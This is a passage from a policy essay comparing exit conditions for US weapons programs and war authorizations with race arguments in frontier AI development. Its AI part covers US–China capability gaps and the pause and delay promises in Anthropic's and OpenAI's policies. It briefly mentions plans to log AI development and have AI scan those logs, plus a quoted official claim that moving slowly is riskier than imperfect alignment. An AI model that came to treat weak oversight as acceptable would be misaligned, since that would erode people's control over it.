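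Obama's condition also had little chance of stopping the program. International inspectors could check Iran's uranium, and anyone could watch its missile tests, but only Obama and his successors could decide whether these amounted to a threat. Poland and Romania had come to support the program, because after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 they wanted American troops on their soil whatever Iran did.

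### Cost overruns and the Sentinel missile

Congress based its strongest rule for ending weapons programs on cost, which officials can measure more easily than a threat. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 at first only required the Pentagon to report large cost overruns. Senator John Tower compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

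The law compares the cost of each weapon, with and without development, with both the original estimate and the latest approved one. A rise of 15 per cent over the latest estimate or 30 per cent over the original is a "significant" breach, which the Pentagon only has to report. The thresholds for a "critical" breach are 25 and 50 per cent respectively. If the Pentagon first estimated a missile at $100 million and later approved a revised estimate of $130 million, a cost of $150 million would be a critical breach. It would be 50 per cent over the original estimate, though only about 15 per cent over the revised one. Congress added the original estimate to the test in 2006 because the Pentagon had been able to avoid breaches by revising its estimates. Eleven more programs then turned out to have significant breaches.

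Since 2009, U.S. law has required the Secretary of Defense to end any program with a critical cost breach unless he certifies five things to Congress within 60 days of the report on the overrun. He must certify that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative is acceptable, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. Even then, he must restructure the program, and it loses its approval to proceed until officials grant a new one. Only the first condition has much to do with a threat, and the law does not require him to identify the threat.

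Few programs have been terminated after a cost breach. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches in 47 programs from 1997 to 2009, 39 of them critical. The Pentagon declined to recertify two programs, a Navy missile defense system and an Army scout helicopter. For 2007 to 2015, the Congressional Research Service lists 24 critical breaches and names three programs that the Pentagon cancelled after one: the Army helicopter, a military radio and the VH-71 presidential helicopter. GAO thought it unclear whether the breach ended the VH-71. POGO, a watchdog group that wants a stricter law, counts four terminations since 2007 in its *Fact Sheet*, but compares them with 37 programs when the underlying figure is 37 breaches.

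Breaches have become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012. Perhaps the threat of termination made officials estimate costs more honestly. But the Pentagon was also starting fewer programs and cancelling troubled ones for other reasons, and few analysts credit the law.

The law can also penalise a government for buying less. The Pentagon cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, and the price of making each one fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the development money was spread over fewer bombs, so the measured cost of each rose by 17 per cent and breached the law's limit. The B-2's average price rose for the same reason. Congress relaxed the rule for such cases in its defense bill for 2012.

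The Sentinel, a new ICBM meant to replace the Minuteman III, is the largest recent test of the presumption of termination. The Minuteman III is a descendant of the missile that Kennedy ordered during the missile-gap years. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel program had a critical breach (Department of Defense). William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, led the review and in July certified that the program should continue. His review put the cost of a modified program at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the earlier estimate, according to The Washington Times (2024). That figure excludes a new warhead expected to cost $15.9 billion, and the Pentagon did not publish a report on the review (Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*).

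Most of the overrun came from silos and launch centers, not the missile. In 2025 the Air Force gave up its plan to reuse the old silos, and it now intends to dig 450 new ones. It may have to buy land for up to 120 of them (Hadley (2026), *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). In October 2026 it announced a new environmental review. A program official said in February that Sentinel should regain the approval it lost in 2024 by the end of the year, but that the new price was not ready (Defense One (2026)). The price was still not ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). The Air Force expects a first flight in 2027 (Stassis (2026), *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*), although GAO gave a date of March 2028 seven months earlier. The missile should enter service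 in the early 2030s instead of 2029 (Air Force Times (2026), *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

Sentinel has not outlived its threat, since Russia and China both have nuclear missiles, but its case suggests that a legal presumption that a program will end is not very hard to overcome. One of LaPlante's five points was that no cheaper alternative would do. Yet GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) found that, because of Sentinel's delays, the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. GAO also warns that the old missiles will be hard to maintain for that long, so its finding doesn't prove LaPlante wrong. But outsiders might have judged the alternatives differently, and LaPlante worked for the department that wanted the missile.

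### War authorizations

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized the president to use force against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" were responsible or had sheltered those responsible. The president therefore judges who the enemy is, and much of his evidence is secret. The law set no end date, so the power continues if Congress does nothing. Presidents have since used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, such as the Islamic State. The law is still the main legal authority for fighting that group and al-Qaeda, according to an article in National Security Journal.

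Congress has sometimes set a date for ending a military deployment. In October 1983 it authorized American troops to stay in Lebanon for 18 months, but President Reagan withdrew them the following February, after a bomb had killed 241 servicemen, so the deadline never applied. In 1993 Congress cut off money for most operations in Somalia after March 1994, a date President Clinton had already chosen, and the troops left by then.

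The Iraq authorizations of 1991 and 2002 had no end date either. The first was for driving Iraq out of Kuwait, which was done by February 1991. The second was mainly about Saddam Hussein, whom Iraq executed in 2006. But administrations of both parties occasionally cited them afterward as a legal basis for operations in Iraq and the region, according to the American Society of International Law. The House voted to repeal both in June 2021 and the Senate in March 2023 (JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025)). The votes came in different Congresses, so neither repeal became law.

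The repeal of the Iraq war authorizations finally passed as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate added it in October 2025, the House bill also included a repeal, and Trump signed the final bill on 18 December. He had threatened to veto a repeal in his first term but said nothing publicly this time, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). The sponsors called it the first repeal of a war authorization in more than 50 years (Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Kaine & Young Applaud Bipartisan Bill to Formally End Iraq Wars Becoming Law*).

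By then little depended on the Iraq authorizations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* supported the repeal on the grounds that both had achieved their purposes long ago. In the same months, members of Congress tried and failed to stop Trump's ongoing strikes on alleged drug boats. An authorization without an end date ended 34 years after Iraq left Kuwait, once it was hardly needed.

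### Which rules ended anything

The base-closing commissions belong in the comparison because their lists took effect unless Congress rejected them, though the commissions did not respond to any single threat.

| Rule | Who judges | Who can check | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 testing law | Nobody named, so in practice the president | Any country with seismic instruments, except for very small or muffled tests | Tests stay illegal until another state tests, and are legal from then on |
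| Obama's 2009 promise | The American president | Inspectors, for Iran's nuclear work only | Construction continues |
| Nunn-McCurdy, since 2009 | The Defense Department | Congress and its auditors, mostly afterwards | The program ends |
| 2001 authorization | The president | Congress, in part | The power continues |
| Iraq authorizations | The president while in force, and Congress for repeal | Anyone | The power continued |
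| Base closures | An independent commission | Congress and the public | The bases close |

The base-closing commissions ended far more than any other rule here. An independent body chose the bases, and they closed unless the decision was blocked. Nunn-McCurdy also ends programs by default, but the department buying the weapon can prevent this by certifying the program, and usually does. If an independent body had to certify programs instead, more might end, though Congress could still restore the money, as it did for the V-22. Members of Congress seem to have understood how strong the base-closing rule was. After one more round in 2005, they turned down the Pentagon's requests for another.

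A sunset clause would probably do less to end weapons programs than one might expect, because American weapons already have something close to one. The Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, and in practice it votes on military spending every year. Congress still kept funding the F-22 for nearly two decades after the Soviet collapse. A regular vote gives opponents a chance to end a program, but its supporters will usually win if factories in 45 states depend on it. An expiration date is more useful for a legal power with no such constituency, like the Iraq war authorizations, which Congress would have been spared decades of delay in repealing if they had ended automatically after five years.

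### How a rival can exploit an exit condition

The argument against exit conditions is that a rival can see what it must do, or appear to do, to end the program. A rival might pretend to stop and continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It might meet the literal terms of the condition but keep the most important part of the threat. If Obama had cancelled the missile defense bases because of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could have kept improving its missiles, and there would have been no bases to defend against them. Or a rival might actually stop, wait until the other side's engineers have found new jobs, and start again.

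The danger of stopping a program depends on how quickly a country can detect a rival's secret restart and rebuild. Suppose the rival would need 36 months to build a weapon and the country that stopped would need 24 months to rebuild its own. The country is safe if it discovers the restart within 12 months. If discovery takes 20 months, the rival will have the weapon eight months earlier. Nixon's advisers expected to need two or three years to rebuild an American biological arsenal, and the West did not grasp the scale of the Soviet program for nearly twenty years, so they failed this test badly. The delay did little harm because they had not been relying on matching the Soviets. It might have done great harm with a weapon that could be deterred only by the same kind of weapon.

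Good detection and a small, skilled workforce kept in reserve both shorten the dangerous period, and they usually cost much less than full production. A law can also let one side resume as soon as a rival restarts, as the 1992 law did. That law's weakness was that a test by any country would permanently end the American ban on testing. A narrower law would have kept the ban after India's test but lifted it after a Russian one.

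An exit condition can also give a rival a reason to stop, which a program with no stated end cannot do. This works only if the rival believes the promise. Lavrov had some reason to conclude in 2015 that American promises of this kind were unreliable, because the United States could decide afterwards what they had meant, though Saddam Hussein had been offered even less.

The leading side does not always lose by holding back. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes specialists who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

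## The argument that AI must be built because a rival is building it

Leo Szilard and the other refugees who pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Many people now defend the rapid development of frontier AI, the most capable current models, similarly. Race framing means defending the speed or scale of a program on the grounds that a rival will otherwise get there first. For AI, the argument rests on three claims: somebody will soon build very powerful AI whatever any one developer does, it matters greatly who leads, and the speaker would use it better than the rival would. If all three are true, a developer that slows down only lets somebody worse take the lead.

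The rival is sometimes a company and sometimes a country. One company may fear that another will be careless, or will keep the power for itself. People who make the national version of the argument fear that China's government will use AI to control its own people and threaten others. These fears can support opposite policies. A law that slows every company down would help if the danger is a careless company, but a law that binds only American companies looks like a mistake if the danger is China.

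### How the rival changed

OpenAI began with Google as its rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December, and the emails came out in Musk's later lawsuit against it.

By 2017 Altman was telling American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by Transformer, places it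 in a longer history of companies invoking China to ask for money or lighter rules.

The investigation takes a side. Its author worked from a forthcoming paper written with Transformer's editor and two others, who think Silicon Valley has overstated the race. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the idea of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded two research groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses all of this. Its criticism of the research groups is more believable because it goes against its funder's interests. Its criticism of companies that fight regulation deserves more caution, since a foundation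 worried about catastrophe would probably welcome it.

China had given Washington some cause for concern. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

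President Trump kept China as the rival. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies lead China by 12 to 24 months, and in the other, China is only a few months behind and uses AI more effectively.

### What counts as winning

For many of Biden's officials, winning meant reaching AGI first. They adopted the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2014 as enough technological superiority for complete world domination. If such an advantage exists, coming second by a few months could be a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a widely read 2024 essay and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power. He then started a hedge fund that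 invests in chips, energy companies and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, exporting American technology helps to win the race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chips reaching China because Chinese developers lack compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train and run models). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Each company cites the race in support of a policy it would profit from.

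The race with China became a standard argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar claims from supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. OpenAI's suggestions for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

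These meanings of winning overlapped, since Zuckerberg was already citing China as an argument against regulation in 2018. They look partly like replacement rationales, because the prize changed from AGI to market share while the companies kept asking for more data centres and fewer rules. But chip policy changed along with the meaning of winning, mostly because new officials held different beliefs. The case for opportunism is stronger against a single company that changes which rival it cites, as OpenAI did within two years.

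### Whether China is running the same race

The strongest form of the argument depends on China trying to reach AGI first. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services, and are not aiming at AGI. Transformer adds that the government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI.

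Governments can hide their aims, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, so what China has done is better evidence of its aims than what it has published. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would need. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

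China also has far fewer good chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. Across all its products, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

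The comparison of sites understates what Chinese developers can use, because they don't rely only on Chinese chips. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which American law does not prevent. It also cites a criminal case over servers worth $2.5 billion that went to China illegally. American policy could narrow the gap too. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

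Anthropic has two reasons for taking China seriously that do not depend on China racing to build AGI. The first is repression, because authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do more of that work. China already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. The second is military, because the Chinese armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating drone swarms. Chan agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defense.

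Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Arbel and Tokson, it has documented more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to DeepSeek and two other companies. Chan thinks distillation is serious but cannot explain all of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models. Both sides have interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict, and Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

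These two cases mostly concern different questions. Chan and Transformer argue persuasively that Beijing has no crash program for AGI, and Altman's 2017 claim looks unfounded. But a model built for factories and offices can also plan a cyberattack or sort through intercepted messages, so peaceful economic aims do not make Chinese AI harmless. Anthropic's evidence supports a lasting worry about what an authoritarian government will do with a general-purpose technology, but it gives much less support to the idea that a single breakthrough will decide the competition. The abuses in Xinjiang, for example, relied on facial recognition and data collection rather than frontier models, and an American lead in those models did not prevent them.

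Race framing can also help create the rival it describes. Chan says American chip controls pushed Beijing into what he calls a Manhattan Project-like program, for semiconductors rather than AGI. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Chinese planners can cite the American program just as Soviet officials cited the American biological weapons program, except that the American AI program is real and growing.

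### How far behind Chinese models are

In this debate, the lead usually means how many months one country's best models are ahead of the other's. It is hard to measure because companies release models at irregular intervals, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores between an American model from January and a better one from March. The lag is six months when measured from the January model and four when measured from the March model. Drawing a smooth curve through the American scores gives a figure in between.

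The choice of tests can make a bigger difference. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was only about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that are not public. DeepSeek's model scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, against 99 per cent for the best American model, but 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Models can do well on public tests because the questions have leaked into their training data, so eight months is probably the better estimate of the gap. The gap may have been larger, since CAISI compared only publicly released models, and Anthropic had shared its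 strongest model, Mythos Preview, only with selected partners.

Some estimates give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a difference in scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports such figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, also gives the gap this way. These percentages can't easily be converted into months. If most models score above 90 per cent on a test, the leaders will seem close together even when they differ a lot on harder work.

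The same model can look close to its rivals on one measure and far behind on another. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world for overall intelligence soon after its release in July 2026. That same month, a British and American study found it well behind US rivals at hacking (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

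Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a technology commentator's newsletter, that in November the American government and AI companies moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. Two days earlier, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall further behind. Both give the same figure and may have taken it from the same source.

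| Date | Source | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Seven months on average, between four and 14 | Index of general capability |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | Two to three months, down from 12 to 14 | "Recent market data" |
| April 2026 | Chan | Several months or more | Industry tests |
| May 2026 | CAISI | About eight months | Government tests, some of them private |
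| May 2026 | DeepSeek's figures, in CAISI | About two months | Tests that DeepSeek selected |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months | Other people's estimates |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | 6 per cent, down from 9 in May | Difference in scores |
| July 2026 | Shen | 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 | Hacking tests, Kimi K3 against top American models |
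| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3 per cent | Difference in performance |
| November 2026 | Parekh | Nine months, up from three to six | Commentary on new restrictions |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to nine months | Forecast |

The best-documented estimates, from CAISI and Epoch AI, suggest that Chinese models lag by seven or eight months, though they probably came closer over the summer. The November figures describe what the new restrictions might do, since it is too early to measure their effect. A rival seven months behind is a real competitor, unlike the German bomb project in 1944, but it is well short of the lead that American politicians claimed the Soviet Union had during the missile gap. People can therefore describe the same evidence as a comfortable lead or a narrow escape, depending on what they want the government to do.

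### A race without a finish line

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor is wrong. The space race had an obvious end, reaching the Moon, but nobody can say what event would end an AI race. Knowledge also spreads, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its followers too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a similar one four months later. On this view, a country could win for good only by crippling its rival, and few people who talk about winning say they want that.

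One reply is that AI may soon improve itself, so that even a short lead would grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually give diminishing returns and because electricity and factories would limit the pace. Anthropic expects more computing power to produce better methods, which would make the lead last. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, including the one in machinery for making the most advanced chips, which is part of the lead Anthropic wants to protect. They differ more over whether keeping Anthropic's broader lead is worth giving up ordinary safety regulation.

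Graylin objects to the argument's logic. He thinks Washington treats the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. If that is right, no news about China could make it sensible to slow down. He prefers to model the contest as a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. The best choice in that game depends on what the other hunter will do, so information about him matters a great deal. But Graylin's stag is superintelligence, and his version assumes that a country pursuing it alone will get nothing. People who fear a Chinese breakthrough believe that one country could get it alone, so the game leaves out the outcome they fear.

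The history of the atomic bomb gives some support both for and against this argument. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen grants that the Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He is less sure that coming second, or even fourth, mattered as much in the Cold War. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects that if American laboratories built superintelligence, Chinese ones would soon follow, much as the Soviet Union did with the bomb.

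Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. It still wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly so that democracies can set the rules for AI, and partly because a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly. The second reason makes sense only if the leaders would use a longer lead to take more care, which is a separate matter from promising to slow or pause. Giving up the finish line also removes the most obvious exit condition, reaching AGI first, because a contest for advantage lasts as long as the rival does. In the future Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

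## Would AI development slow if the rival fell behind or stopped?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come close to answering yes. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he would prefer AI to develop more slowly but could not slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and he was confident that they could work it out. Hassabis said at Davos that he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it.

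By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That pressure comes from American companies as well as Chinese ones.

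In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave China as the only reason the United States could not pause AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Taken literally, this means that the United States could pause if China did. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He did not propose to halt training, and he thought companies could gain the time they needed without giving up America's lead.

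### Anthropic's promise to delay if it leads

Anthropic has also put promises in writing, which commit it to more than speeches do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the original version to pause development, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

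Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, politicians had turned from safety towards competitiveness, and no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. It added in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it dropped the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

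In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic insider had anticipated such complaints on the day of the change. The insider wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, the original promise was weaker than many people thought.

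The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a promise that applies when the company is ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it cannot yet do so, it must delay developing and releasing models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

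This is a narrow exit condition for a race. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant" or give a number of months, and no outsider decides whether it is ahead. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether development goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create the risk anyway.

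The condition also covers every competitor. If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, Anthropic would still have no duty to delay while OpenAI or Google was close to a similar model. The duty would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that neither was close, and companies often keep their strongest models private. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its newest product had proved a famous mathematical conjecture. Even in Iraq, where inspectors could visit the sites, it was hard to prove that the suspected weapons did not exist.

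### What meeting the threshold changed

Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would be an 81-fold gain.

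On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. On 9 November, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

The promise to delay applies to models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the first part of the condition may now hold. The second part, clear evidence that nobody else is close, almost certainly does not, because OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The announcement therefore seems to bring in only the measures Anthropic had planned to take regardless of its rivals. These include ambitious security research, outside review of its risk reports, and logging all critical AI development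 and having AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked Anthropic's earlier assessment and found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

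METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that fear of competitors also limits what the public can learn about a promise that depends on what those competitors do.

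There is some evidence that Anthropic acted in good faith. In July it narrowed the definition of the threshold so that faster AI research would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. Four months later, it declared the threshold met anyway, shortly before selling shares to the public.

A Chinese halt might matter more for another promise in the same policy. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. The promise would not apply if even one of those developers were careless or secretive. If Chinese developers stopped, Anthropic would only have to assess a few companies, nearly all of them American, and some may admit outside evaluators.

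### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

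OpenAI's promise to stop competing would take effect if a rival got ahead, not if one fell behind or stopped. A Chinese laboratory's success probably would not trigger it either, because OpenAI would judge whether the laboratory had the right values. The clause mainly tests how OpenAI treats American competitors. By September 2026 its leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI, and Anthropic was at least as close to it by many measures, but OpenAI has kept competing. It can say that no rival is clearly closer to AGI, or that no rival is careful enough, and nobody else has the authority to overrule it.

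In OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, and these do not depend on a rival. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their pledge that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Also on 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met.

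### Twelve months ahead of China, one month ahead at home

Suppose an American company is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese developer and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it alone stops work, the American competitor catches up after a month, while the Chinese developer is still 11 months behind.

A company that cared only about staying ahead of China could stay paused for most of a year. Another American company would take first place, but the country would keep its lead. If the company resumes after a month, it is responding to the American competitor, whatever it says about China. The company might answer that the competitor is less careful and that losing to it would also be dangerous. Amodei makes a similar argument when he writes that a leading company can do more to pull the others towards better safety practices. That may be a good reason to stay ahead, but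 it concerns the American competitor and would still apply if China stopped.

The two American companies could wait much longer if they waited together. With a 12-month lead, they could wait up to 12 months before China drew level, or six if they wanted to keep a six-month margin. But the best estimates in 2026 put the lead at about seven or eight months, so keeping that margin would leave them only a month or two.

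The same arithmetic applies to Amodei's November proposal that companies be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If a company produces three such models a year and each wait sets it back by its full length, it would lose 42 days a year to 14-day waits. A one-month lead over an American competitor that did not wait would be gone in under nine months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would set all American companies back six to nine months a year, so a 12-month lead over China would last between 16 months and two years.

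These figures are probably too pessimistic, since researchers would have other work during a wait. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would slow down somewhat too. Still, a company acting alone can risk only short delays, while a law binding all American companies could impose longer ones without immediately ending the country's lead.

### Why development would probably continue

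In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if China stopped. Altman and Brockman likewise write about AI from commercial, national and human points of view, and a Chinese halt would mainly affect the national one.

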